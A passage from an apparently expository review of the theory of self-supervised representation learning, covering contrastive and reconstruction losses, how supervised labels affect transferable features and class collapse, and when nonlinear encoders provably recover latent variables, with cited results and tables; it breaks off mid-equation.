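Lin and Mei also give an example where minimising the SimCLR loss produces a linear encoder with low sufficiency. The inputs are Gaussian. The augmentation sets half of the coordinates to zero, adds Gaussian noise to all of them and rescales each half to unit length. With $n$ unlabelled pairs, the sufficiency of the learned encoder is at most of order $\sqrt{dp/n}$. Since the regression bound contains the square root of the sufficiency, the resulting error falls only with the fourth root of $n$. For 10,000 coordinates, ten features and 10 million pairs, that gives about 0.3, compared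 with 0.1 for the sampling term of Ji and colleagues. The rate is slower because Lin and Mei's argument is more general.

The hidden constant in this case grows very quickly when the augmentation adds little noise. Keeping it moderate requires noise with variance of order $\sqrt p$ times that of the retained coordinates, or about three times as large with ten features. Noise of that size changes a linear target considerably, which raises $\epsilon_{\mathrm{aug}}$. More noise therefore makes the encoder easier to learn but the target harder to predict from a view, so the bound is useful only if some intermediate noise level keeps both terms small.

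### Predicting one part of the input from another

Two papers from August 2020 use the statistical relation between two parts of an input to show that the predictor is linear. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) studies reconstruction, in which the encoder takes one part, $s$, and predicts the other, $t$, with squared error, much as a masked autoencoder does.

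Suppose the target $y$ takes $k$ values and the two parts are independent once $y$ is known. Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with photographs of deserts, forests and seas. Given the label, the rest of the photograph adds little to a guess about the background colour. The best prediction of $t$ from $s$ is then

$$\psi(s)=\mathbb E[t\mid s]=\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(y=y_j\mid s)\;\mathbb E[t\mid y=y_j].$$

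The network can predict $t$ only through $y$, so its output is a mixture of $k$ fixed vectors, weighted by the probabilities of the $k$ values of $y$. If those vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can recover the probabilities from the output. The best prediction of $y$ from $s$ is a weighted sum of the same probabilities, so it is linear in the features, even if it is a complicated function of $s$.

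In the simplest case, $y$ is 1 or −1 and each part is a Gaussian cloud centred on one of two opposite points, depending on $y$. The best prediction of $y$ from $s$ is an S-shaped curve, which is not linear in $s$ but is exactly linear in $\psi(s)$. The linear probe can therefore match the best predictor of any kind on $s$, and with $m$ labels its excess risk is of order $k/m$ times the variance of the label noise.

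For a continuous target, $k$ is the number of levels its range is divided into, so a finer division weakens the guarantee. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in a model of text. Each document mixes $k$ topics in continuous proportions, the encoder predicts the words in the second half of the document from those in the first, and the target is linear in the expected topic proportions. A number of labels proportional to $k$ is still enough if the topics use sufficiently different words.

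Exact independence is rare, and Lee and colleagues say so. Their main theorem allows for a hidden variable, such as the architectural style of a building, and for some dependence that remains even when both the target and the hidden variable are known. The excess risk is then at most of order

$$\sigma_y^2\,\frac{p}{m}+\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}^2+\epsilon_{\mathrm{pre}}^2}{\beta^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The quantity $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$ measures the remaining dependence, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{pre}}$ measures how far the trained encoder is from the ideal one, and $\beta$ is larger when $t$ depends more strongly on the target and the hidden variable. As in Lin and Mei's bound, more labels reduce only the part with $p/m$. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the rest may require fine-tuning the encoder.

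#### Prediction and unequal noise

The spiked covariance model also satisfies conditional independence, with the core features as the hidden variable, when the noise is independent across coordinates, so we can compare this kind of reconstruction with exact recovery. In the four-coordinate example with Gaussian data, let $s$ be the first two coordinates, whose noise variances are 9 and 1, and let $t$ be the last two.

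Solving the prediction problem gives a feature proportional to $s_1/9+s_2$. This feature weights each coordinate by the inverse of its noise variance, as the best linear predictor does, and leaves 47% of the target's variance unexplained, the minimum possible from these two coordinates. The core direction restricted to the same coordinates, $s_1+s_2$, leaves 71% unexplained. Predicting $t$ with squared error penalises a feature that contains noise, because the noise in $s$ does not help predict $t$. The simplified contrastive loss of Ji and colleagues has no such penalty, so it finds the core direction but not the best one. The disadvantage of exact recovery under unequal noise therefore comes from that loss and not from self-supervised learning in general.

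#### Redundant views

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, replace conditional independence with redundancy, the assumption that each view alone predicts the target $y$ almost as well as both together. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be the mean squared difference between the best prediction from $s$ alone and the best prediction from both views, and define $\varepsilon_t$ in the same way for $t$. Their predictor infers from $s$ what $t$ is likely to be, then averages the predictions of $y$ that those values of $t$ would give. They prove that its mean squared difference from the best prediction with both views is at most $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_s}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_t})^2$. If both quantities are 0.01, the bound is 0.04.

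Contrastive learning makes this two-step predictor linear. Tosh and colleagues train a classifier to tell genuine pairs of views from pairs assembled at random. An ideal classifier reveals the ratio $g(s,t)$ between the probability of seeing $s$ and $t$ together and the probability of seeing them together by chance. With this ratio, one can write the two-step predictor as an average over randomly drawn examples $t_1,\dots,t_q$ of the second view:

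$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[y\mid t]\;\big|\;s\big]\ \approx\ \frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}g(s,t_j)\,\mathbb E[y\mid t_j].$$

If the features of $s$ are the $q$ ratios $g(s,t_1),\dots,g(s,t_q)$, the sum is linear in them. The approximation adds an error of order $1/q$. Because $q$ is the number of features, not labels, increasing it improves the best probe but makes its weights harder to estimate. Tosh and colleagues also analyse encoders that learn their features directly, which is closer to what SimCLR does.

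Lee and colleagues compare the probe with the best prediction from one part of the input, while Tosh and colleagues compare it with the best prediction from both parts. In the four-coordinate example, the two halves are conditionally independent, so the probe on the reconstruction feature has no excess risk relative to the best prediction from one half. Its excess risk relative to the best prediction from both halves is 0.23, because using both would reduce the unexplained variance from 47% to 24%. The halves are not redundant in the sense of Tosh and colleagues, and their bound of 0.61 is too loose to be useful here.

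Redundancy can also hold without conditional independence. Two large crops of the same photograph may both show the dog well enough to predict its breed, but they also share the weather, the lighting and the kind of grass. This shared background doesn't make the prediction worse if there are enough features and labels, but it can increase the number needed. Tosh and colleagues show that an exact representation needs at most as many features as there are values of a hidden variable that makes the views independent. If the target has ten values and the background has 100, that variable can have 1,000 values. Lee and colleagues' bound gives the same count. The probe may then have to estimate 1,000 weights instead of ten, which can raise the number of labels needed a hundredfold even though the background does not affect the target.

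## How labels change which features are recovered

Two crops of one photograph of a dog share the dog, the grass and the weather, so training an encoder to match them favours features that describe all three. Labels make it possible to pair different photographs of the same breed instead. These pairs have almost nothing in common except the breed, so background features no longer help to match them. An encoder trained on them should recognise breeds better, but it should be worse at predicting rain or the dog's distance from the camera, because its training did not favour features for either.

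### Supervised contrastive learning

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a training loss. The set-up is the same as in SimCLR, except that each view's positives now include every other view in the batch with the same label. If $z_i$ is the output for view $i$, scaled to unit length, and $P(i)$ is the set of its positives, the loss is

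$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}} .$$

With 6,144 images in a batch and 1,000 equally common classes, a view has about 13 positives, compared with one in SimCLR. Moving the average over positives inside the loss's logarithm lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%.

Khosla and colleagues got the 78.7% by freezing the trained encoder and fitting a linear classifier on the ImageNet labels. SimCLR reached 70.2% in their comparison. The same network reached 77.6% when they trained it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Most of the gain over SimCLR therefore came from using labels, and the contrastive form of the loss added about one percentage point.

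The gain disappeared on other datasets. The average score after fine-tuning on 12 of them was 84.3% for supervised contrastive learning, 84.7% for cross-entropy and 84.8% for SimCLR. Supervised contrastive learning did better than SimCLR on cat and dog breeds (93.5% against 89.2%) and worse on SUN397, a dataset of scenes (58.0% against 63.5%). These two differences are in the expected direction, because ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds and are mostly objects. But fine-tuning changes the encoder, so these scores don't show what a linear probe would have recovered from the original features.

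### Linear probes on twelve datasets

Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison with frozen encoders in *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of five losses: cross-entropy, the self-supervised loss of MoCo-v2, the supervised contrastive loss, and each supervised loss combined with the self-supervised one. They fitted linear probes on 12 datasets, including satellite images, chest X-rays, handwritten characters and Japanese illustrations. They tuned the probe's settings separately for each dataset, which Karthik and colleagues did not do in their matched comparison.

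| Training loss | ImageNet (%) | Linear probe, mean of 12 (%) | Fine-tuned, mean of 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6 | 75.7 | 88.1 |
| Self-supervised | 66.1 | 79.7 | 88.4 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.3 |
| Cross-entropy + self-supervised | 77.5 | 80.2 | 88.4 |
| Supervised contrastive + self-supervised | 77.1 | 81.3 | 88.6 |

Linear probes scored lowest on the cross-entropy network's features on all 12 datasets, although cross-entropy beat self-supervised training by more than 10 points on ImageNet. Differences in augmentation explain almost none of the low probe scores. When Islam and colleagues retrained the cross-entropy network with colour distortion and blur, its average probe score rose only to 75.9%.

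The supervised contrastive results suggest that labels do not always harm transfer. Probes on this encoder were on average 5 points better than probes on the cross-entropy encoder, which was trained with the same labels, and 1.2 points better than probes on the self-supervised encoder. The lead over self-supervised training falls to 0.6 points without ImageNet-Sketch, a dataset of drawings of ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. The self-supervised encoder was ahead on seven of the 12 datasets, including all the satellite and medical ones, but never by more than 1.7 points.

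The combined losses did better on average than either of their parts, but the best mixture depended on the test. When Islam and colleagues varied the weight on the self-supervised loss alongside cross-entropy, ImageNet accuracy peaked at a weight of 1 and average transfer accuracy at a weight of 2. Similarly, in a smaller experiment with few labels, adding the self-supervised loss to supervised contrastive learning lowered accuracy on new classes from the pretraining collection from 75.2% to 72.8%, but raised the average on the 12 other datasets from 62.8% to 63.5%. Adding it to cross-entropy improved both scores, so better transfer doesn't always mean lower accuracy on the original task.

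### Labels that depend on every core feature

Ji and colleagues tried to explain this pattern with their linear model. They start with a source task whose labels involve all the core features. The data fall into $r+1$ classes, each a Gaussian cloud around its own mean, and the class means span the $r$ core directions. The training loss is the self-supervised contrastive loss plus $\alpha$ times a supervised one, which pairs different inputs from the same class. With $m$ labelled inputs per class, the expected sine distance is at most of order

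$$\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{self}}+\alpha\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{lab}}}{1+\alpha},\qquad \epsilon_{\mathrm{lab}}=\sqrt{dr/m},$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the earlier bound for self-supervised training alone, masking bias included. The result is a weighted average of that error and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{lab}}$, the sampling error from the labelled data, which comes with no bias.

The bias disappears because labelled pairs don't need masking. Two views of one input share its noise unless they have no coordinates in common. Two different inputs from the same class have independent noise, so on average only the signal contributes to the products of their coordinates, including the diagonal entries that masking would delete. In the four-coordinate example where the first coordinate carries twice as much signal as the others, masking leaves a sine distance of 0.21 even with infinite data, while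 using labelled pairs would recover the direction exactly.

Recovering the core features from labels alone may take a lot of data. With 10 core features, 10,000 coordinates and 10 million unlabelled inputs, the self-supervised error is about 0.13, ignoring constants. Reaching the same error with labels alone would take about 6 million labelled inputs per class. With 1,000 per class, the error bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because the sine distance can't exceed about 3.2.

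### Too few source tasks

To study transfer, Ji and colleagues return to regression and the spiked covariance model. They use $T$ source tasks, each with $m$ labelled inputs. The target of task $t$ is $y^t=\langle w_t,z\rangle/\nu$, where the unit vector $w_t$ determines how much each core feature contributes. They train on the self-supervised loss plus a term, weighted by $\alpha$, that rewards statistical dependence between the features and the targets. In the linear form used here, that term is proportional to the squared length of the covariance between the features and each target.

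The noise in an input is unrelated to the target, so with enough labels, the covariance between input and target points exactly along the core direction that the task uses. It contains no information about perpendicular directions. If training uses only labels and there are $T$ tasks and $r > T$ core features, the encoder learns at most $T$ directions, and learning the other $r-T$ would not reduce the loss.

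Ji and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats or dogs in front of sand or forest. If the source task is to classify the background, features of the animals are not useful for supervised training, but self-supervised training keeps them because they help distinguish photographs.

Their theorem assumes that $T<r$, that the vectors $w_t$ are perpendicular to one another and that $\alpha$ exceeds some constant. The expected excess risk on a new target that is linear in the core features is then at most of order

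$$\sqrt{r-T}\left(\frac{r\log d}{d}+\sqrt{\frac dn}+\min\Big\{\alpha T\sqrt{\frac dm},\,1\Big\}\right)+\sqrt T\left(\frac{r\log d}{\alpha d}+\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac dn}+T\sqrt{\frac dm}\right),$$

and the same expression bounds the sine distance.

The part with $\sqrt{r-T}$ concerns the core directions that no source task uses. In it, $r\log d/d$ is the masking bias of self-supervised training and $\sqrt{d/n}$ is its sampling error, and the labels can't reduce either. The labels also add an error, $\alpha T\sqrt{d/m}$, because a finite labelled sample contains chance correlations between noise and targets. A larger $\alpha$ gives those correlations more weight. The minimum caps the error at 1, which is its value when the encoder has missed the unused directions entirely.

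The part with $\sqrt T$ concerns the directions that the tasks use. There, $\alpha$ divides the self-supervised errors, so more weight on the labels shrinks those errors but not the labels' own sampling error, $T\sqrt{d/m}$.

As $\alpha$ tends to infinity, the bound approaches $\sqrt{r-T}+T^{3/2}\sqrt{d/m}$. With ten core features ($r=10$) and eight tasks ($T=8$), the first term is 1.41, and adding more data of either kind does not reduce it.

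Having too few tasks isn't enough to cause this harm. At any fixed $\alpha$, the term $\alpha T\sqrt{d/m}$ vanishes as the number of labels grows. With unlimited labels, a large fixed $\alpha$ would lower the bound to about $\sqrt{(r-T)/r}$ times the self-supervised one, or 0.45 times with eight tasks and ten features. The unlabelled loss can still identify the unused directions when it is a small share of the total, as long as errors in the labelled part don't outweigh it. The directions are lost for certain only when training drops the unlabelled loss altogether.

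The excess risk from losing them depends on the new target. If the target's direction is random, the unused directions account on average for $(r-T)/r$ of its predictable variance, which is a fifth in this example. By the equal-noise formula for excess risk, an encoder that kept the other eight directions exactly would then have an average excess risk of 0.1 when signal and noise are equally strong. The excess risk would be zero for a target that depends only on those eight.

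### Enough diverse tasks

With more tasks than core features, labels alone can recover every direction. The corresponding theorem bounds both the sine distance and the excess risk by a quantity of order

$$\frac{\sqrt r}{1+\alpha}\left(\frac{r\log d}{d}+\sqrt{\frac dn}\right)+T\sqrt{\frac{dr}{m}} .$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the self-supervised errors vanish, including the bias. The sampling error from the labels remains, and when each task has few labels, it can be larger than the errors it replaces. With enough labels per task, supervised training recovers the core features exactly, which masking cannot do.

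The theorem requires the smallest of the $r$ eigenvalues of $\sum_t w_tw_t^\top$ to exceed a constant, so the tasks together must depend substantially on every core direction. Even a thousand tasks would fail this condition if they all depended on the same eight directions and $r > 8$. Adding several nearly identical tasks would help little more than adding one of them.

The factor $T$ in the last term, which implies that extra tasks do harm, is probably a weakness of the bound. The bound relies only on a fixed minimum of coverage, but tasks spread evenly over the core directions would cover each direction better as the number of tasks grew.

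### The transfer simulation

Ji and colleagues tested these predictions with ten core features, 1,000 labelled inputs and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They trained encoders with 11 values of $\alpha$, then fitted a linear predictor for a new task and computed its excess risk. The table gives seven of the 11 values.

| Weight on the labelled loss, $\alpha$ | Excess risk, 8 source tasks | Excess risk, 20 source tasks |
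|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 0.0242 | 0.0223 |
| 0.05 | 0.0199 | 0.0156 |
| 0.37 | 0.0122 | 0.0079 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0055 |
| 2.7 | 0.0184 | 0.0064 |
| 20 | 0.0499 | 0.0067 |
| 148 | 0.0587 | 0.0079 |

With eight tasks, compared with putting almost no weight on the labels, a moderate weight halves the risk but a heavy weight more than doubles it. With 20 tasks, the risk falls to a quarter of its starting value as the weight increases, and stays low. The slight rise at the heaviest weights would be consistent with sampling error in the labels.

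If the 1,000 labelled inputs are per task, as in the theorems, the runs with 20 tasks also had two and a half times as many labels as the runs with eight. That could explain some of their lower risk, but not why the runs with eight tasks did worse at high weights than with almost no labels. The simulation supports the theory's account of risk better than its account of recovery, because the sine distance stayed close to 2 in every run, even with 20 tasks.

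### What deep networks add

In the linear model, a label matters only through the core directions it uses. Although ImageNet has 1,000 classes, all of them distinguish images by the kind of object shown. Ericsson and Gouk predicted the positions of facial landmarks less accurately from supervised features than from ordinary MoCo-v2 features. In the theory's terms, these positions would be directions that no source task uses.

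The deep-learning experiment closest to the simulation is from Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with seven mixtures of the supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses, then fitted linear probes on 11 other classification datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 69.1% with an even mixture and 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone.

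A mixture of labels and self-supervision did best, as the theory predicts, but the two extremes ranked in the opposite order from the simulation with eight tasks, where relying on labels was much worse than nearly ignoring them. Here, labels alone beat self-supervision alone by 5 points, and the best mixture was only one point better than labels alone. Perhaps the labels covered most of what was needed for the new datasets, since many of those also involve identifying an object's category. Self-supervision alone beat labels alone on only one of the 11 datasets, which was of food (62.0% against 58.0%).

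#### Class collapse

Lee, Oh and colleagues explain their result differently. With enough dimensions, the supervised contrastive loss is lowest when all images of a class have identical features, a state called class collapse. A probe on fully collapsed features could predict only one value per class. If the classes were dog breeds, the probe could learn each breed's average distance from the camera, but not how the distance varies between photographs of the same breed.

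Adding enough of the self-supervised loss prevents collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues prove that with ten classes, many images per class and a temperature of 0.5, the self-supervised loss needs about 55% of the total weight, and less at lower temperatures. In the ImageNet experiment, the average variance within a class (where total variance is at most 1) was 0.014 with the supervised loss alone, 0.133 with the even mixture and 0.830 with the self-supervised loss alone. Transfer was best when the variance within a class was moderate.

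In class collapse, the labelled loss penalises any difference between images of the same class, so it can remove features that another loss would have kept. The linear theory has no such penalty, and its labelled loss only fails to reward directions that the source tasks don't use.

In *On the Role of Simplicity Bias in Class Collapse and Feature Suppression*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues argue that gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions is a key factor in the collapse of subclasses. They also point out that contrastive training without labels may learn easy, irrelevant features and suppress harder ones that matter for the class. Labels can therefore add features to a representation as well as remove them.

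#### The same labels with different losses

The results that are hardest to explain with the linear theory come from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020). They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine supervised losses, keeping the images and labels the same. Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, at 77.0%, but its features gave the best linear probes on most of eight other datasets. Cosine softmax, a loss that compares only the directions of the feature and weight vectors, raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.9% but lowered probe accuracy from 74.6% to 62.0% on food and from 60.3% to 36.7% on car models.

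The labels never changed, so these differences can't be explained by which directions the labels use. Kornblith and colleagues found that every loss that beat cross-entropy on ImageNet also separated the classes more, apparently by reducing the variation within each class. This finding fits class collapse better than it fits a shortage of tasks.

They also found that the networks differed mainly in their last few layers. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap in accuracy, with averages across the eight datasets of 86.2% for cross-entropy and 85.1% for cosine softmax. Islam and colleagues also found that fine-tuning almost erased the differences between losses. Much of the information the probes missed was therefore probably still in earlier layers. A linear encoder has no earlier layers, so the theorems can't distinguish features lost in training from features missing only at the output.

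If information is lost mostly near the output, discarding the last layers should help. *No Reason for No Supervision* (2022) describes adding a small projection network between the encoder and the label loss during ordinary supervised training and removing it afterwards. The design of that network controls the trade-off between training-task accuracy and transfer.

#### More varied labels

In the depth comparison on indoor scenes, image-text encoders did much worse than DINOv3, while encoders trained partly on object outlines came close to it. The theorem's coverage condition would predict this, since outlines contain spatial information that captions leave out. A simple count of tasks would instead predict that image-text encoders recover nearly everything, because captions are far more varied than 1,000 class names.

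These encoders also differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive. The mixing experiments are better controlled, but they measured classification and object detection, and a network can do well on both without encoding depth linearly. A direct test would hold the images, network and loss fixed, change only the training labels, and then fit linear probes to continuous targets that only some of those labels depend on.

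## When a nonlinear encoder recovers the latent variables

If a dog in a photograph moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixels change, and which ones change depends on where the dog was. The dog's position is not a linear function of the pixels, so a linear encoder can't recover it. Theories of deep encoders use a more general model, in which an unknown function $g$, the generator, turns latent variables $z$, such as the dog's position and colour, into an image $x=g(z)$. The generator can be highly nonlinear, but most of the theory assumes it is invertible, so the image determines the latent variables exactly.

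The latent variables are identifiable if every encoder that fully minimises the training loss returns them up to some simple transformation. The transformations that count as simple differ between theorems, and only some of them let a linear probe recover the latent variables.

### Affine recovery and linear probes

An encoder recovers the latent variables up to an affine map if

$$f(x)=Az+b$$

for some fixed matrix $A$ and vector $b$. If $A$ has full column rank, which requires at least as many features as latent variables, the features determine $z$. For any target $w^\top z+c$, a linear probe with weights $\beta=A(A^\top A)^{-1}w$ and intercept $c-\beta^\top b$ is then exactly right. In the spiked covariance model, even perfect recovery of the core subspace left noise in the features. Here the only remaining errors are label noise and the error from estimating $\beta$ with a limited number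 of labels.

The guarantee covers only linear functions of $z$. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a square frame and the encoder returns its two coordinates. A linear probe predicts the horizontal position with an R-squared of 1. The R-squared is 0.95 for the distance from one corner, because that distance grows fairly steadily along the diagonal, and 0 for the distance from the centre.

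Some theorems show only that the features are an invertible function of the latent variables, possibly a highly nonlinear one. Such features keep all the information about the latent variables, but a linear probe may be unable to extract it. Other theorems show that each feature equals a single latent variable, up to order, sign and scale. A least-squares probe does no better with these features than with any invertible linear mixture of the latent variables, because it can undo the mixing.

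### Why single images are not enough

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled images alone are not enough to identify the latent variables that produced them. For any two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many invertible maps mix them all together without changing their joint distribution. A generator that started from the mixed variables could produce exactly the same images, so no method that uses only the images can distinguish the original variables from the mixed ones.

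The mixing can be bad enough that a linear probe fails. One example starts with two independent standard normal latent variables and rotates each point $z$ about the origin by $\|z\|^2$ radians, so points farther out turn through larger angles. The rotated coordinates have the same normal distribution as the originals and determine them exactly, but a linear probe on the rotated coordinates explains only 4% of the variance in either original.

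The swirled features would also satisfy LeJEPA's Gaussian requirement, so that requirement can't identify the latent variables by itself. The recovery theorem of Klindt and colleagues therefore needs its condition on how the views differ.

### How contrastive learning inverts the generator

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that pairs of views can supply the missing information. They assume that the latent vectors lie on a sphere, spread uniformly over it, and that the partner $\tilde z$ of a latent vector $z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere:

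$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa z^\top\tilde z}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the two views more alike. They differ by the same amount in every direction, so no latent variable changes more than another.

The proof first shows that, with unlimited negatives, minimising InfoNCE is the same as fitting a model in which the probability of a partner $\tilde x$ of $x$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau}$. The best fit matches the true distribution, which requires $f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)=\kappa\tau\,z^\top\tilde z$ for every pair. The encoder must therefore preserve the angle between any two latent vectors. The only maps of a sphere that do so are rotations and reflections, which are linear. A swirl changes the angles between some points, so it would raise the loss.

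Zimmermann and colleagues also proved affine recovery for latent variables in a box or another convex region, provided that the loss compares features using the same distance function as the true distribution of partners.

#### Tests with known latent variables

In the first experiments, a random network with three hidden layers turned ten latent variables into observations. When the data matched the assumptions, a linear regression between the learned features and the latent variables had an R-squared of 99.4%, compared with 67.0% for the raw observations and 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true latent variables. R-squared was at least 98.1% under 11 combinations of assumptions that did not match the data. However, it dropped sharply when the latent vectors as a whole were more tightly clustered than the partners of any single vector, because a partner is then no easier to recognise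 than a random input.

Zimmermann and colleagues then built 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of a teapot under a spotlight. Ten latent variables control the teapot's position, rotation and colour, the background colour, and the spotlight's position and colour. The table shows the R-squared on held-out images.

| How the positive pairs differ | Space of the features | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|
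| Gaussian change in latent variables | Box, as the theory requires | 96.7 |
| Laplace-distributed change in latent variables | Box | 96.9 |
| Gaussian change in latent variables | Unbounded | 96.4 |
| Gaussian change in latent variables | Sphere | 65.7 |
| SimCLR's image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5 |

The last row is closest to ordinary contrastive learning, and its score is less than half of the 98.7% that a supervised encoder reached. Part of the gap comes from the sphere, since no affine map can take a box onto a sphere. Replacing the controlled pairs with image augmentations lowered the score by another 20 points. The controlled pairs were made by selecting images with similar latent variables, which requires knowing those variables. These results are good evidence for the theorem, but they also suggest its conclusion may be far from true for standard SimCLR training.

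Real video provides more natural positive pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues paired nearby frames from KITTI Masks, a dataset of pedestrian outlines from street scenes. They matched each feature to one latent variable and averaged the correlations. With frames about 0.05 seconds apart, the average was 77.1% when the loss assumed Laplace-distributed changes and 58.3% when it assumed Gaussian ones. Most latent variables tend to change very little between frames, which fits a Laplace distribution better than a Gaussian.

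This correlation is a stricter criterion than a linear probe requires. On 3DIdent, the encoder with unbounded features had a correlation of only 54.9%, despite an R-squared of 96.4%, because its features were mixtures of the latent variables.

### Content and style

Image augmentations change some latent variables more than others. For example, distorting a photograph's colours doesn't move the objects in it. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) divides the latent variables into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which the augmentation can change. The latent variables may depend on each other, and content may influence style.

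An encoder can be trained with a loss that rewards both agreement between views and high entropy, meaning that the features spread out as evenly as possible. InfoNCE approaches this loss as the number of negatives grows. If the encoder has exactly as many features as there are content variables, minimising the loss gives $f(x)=h(c)$, where $c$ is the content and $h$ is some invertible function. The features then contain all of the content and none of the style, except for what the content reveals about the style.

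The function $h$ need not be affine. If there is a single content variable and it is normally distributed, the most evenly spread feature is its percentile. This is an S-shaped function of the variable, and a linear probe on it explains 95% of the variable's variance. With two or more content variables, a good linear fit is not guaranteed, because an encoder can swirl evenly spread features without making them less even. In the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, the random differences between partners fix distances in the feature space. Content never differs between views, so it cannot fix distances in this way.

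Trained networks can do better than this guarantee. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, where content influenced style, linear regression on the features predicted the content with an R-squared of 0.98.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested ordinary augmentations on Causal3DIdent, an extension of 3DIdent with seven kinds of object and dependencies between the latent variables. The table gives accuracy for the object's class and R-squared for the other variables. The predictor for those was nonlinear, so a linear probe might score lower.

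| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Colour distortion removes hue from the representation, as expected, and cropping alone removes position. Neither augmentation changes the object's class, so class should be content in every row, but the encoder recovers it well only when the two are combined. With either one alone, the encoder seems to match views through shortcuts. Adding colour distortion to cropping also makes position recoverable again, although cropping still shifts the object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be difficult to design an image augmentation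 that leaves specific latent variables unchanged.

#### Between content and style

Real augmentations probably change most latent variables a little and some of them a lot. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, allow each latent variable its own amount of change. Ordinary InfoNCE treats a difference in one feature like an equal difference in any other, which suits the equal changes that Zimmermann and colleagues assumed. The modified loss, AnInfoNCE, compares views by

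$$-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\big(f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big)^2,$$

and it learns the weights $\hat\lambda_i$ during training. A latent variable that changes a lot between views can then keep a feature with a small weight, where ordinary InfoNCE might discard it. Rusak and colleagues prove that the best encoder recovers the latent variables up to an orthogonal map, which mixes only variables that change by the same amount. This restores linear recovery for everything that varies at least slightly between views.

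### Matching a Gaussian prediction

The theorems so far concern contrastive losses or the combination of agreement and entropy. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) derives a wider family of methods from the goal of matching the distribution of the features to an assumed model of the latent variables. The objective has one term for how likely the features are under the model and another for their entropy. The entropy term prevents collapse. SimCLR corresponds to a von Mises–Fisher model, and a method much like VICReg follows from a Gaussian model with a different entropy estimator.

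The theorem applies to sequences such as video. It assumes that, given the past, the current latent variables equal some function of the past plus Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. The function can be nonlinear, but its predictions must cover the latent space. The learned model must have the same form, and the encoder must be invertible on the images that occur. An encoder that maximises the objective then recovers the latent variables up to an affine map.

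The argument again uses the noise as a fixed measure of distance. The true latent variables have a Gaussian distribution of the same shape around each prediction. The features must also have Gaussian distributions of one shape, and a curved map from latent variables to features would distort at least some of them. Unlike the theorem for contrastive learning on a sphere, this one places no condition on the overall distribution of the latent variables, and it holds for non-contrastive methods if they truly maximise the objective.

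In one test, a point moved through a two-dimensional nonlinear system with Gaussian noise, and the encoder saw images of a dot after an additional swirling distortion. A linear readout of the learned features predicted the true position with an R-squared of 0.94. Methods that avoid collapse by blocking gradients through one branch of the network, as many non-contrastive methods do, identified this system only approximately. Mikulasch and Zenke attribute this to the rough entropy estimate implicit in such methods.

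### Separating an unpredictable signal from nuisance

In a video of a dog, the dog's partly random movement and the random grain of the camera sensor both make the next frame hard to predict, but the movement is signal and the grain is nuisance. In the theorem on content and style, the encoder discards nuisance, but the signal must be identical in both views. The theorem on Gaussian prediction allows the signal to change at random but assumes there is no nuisance.

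*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) handles both at once. An input depends on a signal $s$ and a nuisance variable $n$. The defining assumption is that once $s$ is known, the context (for example, the earlier frames) provides no further information about $n$. Earlier frames partly predict where the dog is, but they don't help predict the sensor's grain.

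The other assumptions for a Gaussian predictor are that:

- the signal is Gaussian given the context, with a fixed covariance, and the learned model has the same form;
- the contexts are varied enough to move the predicted signal in every direction;
- training reaches an optimum where the model fits the features perfectly and the features keep everything that the context can predict.

Under these conditions,

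$$s=Af(x)+b ,$$

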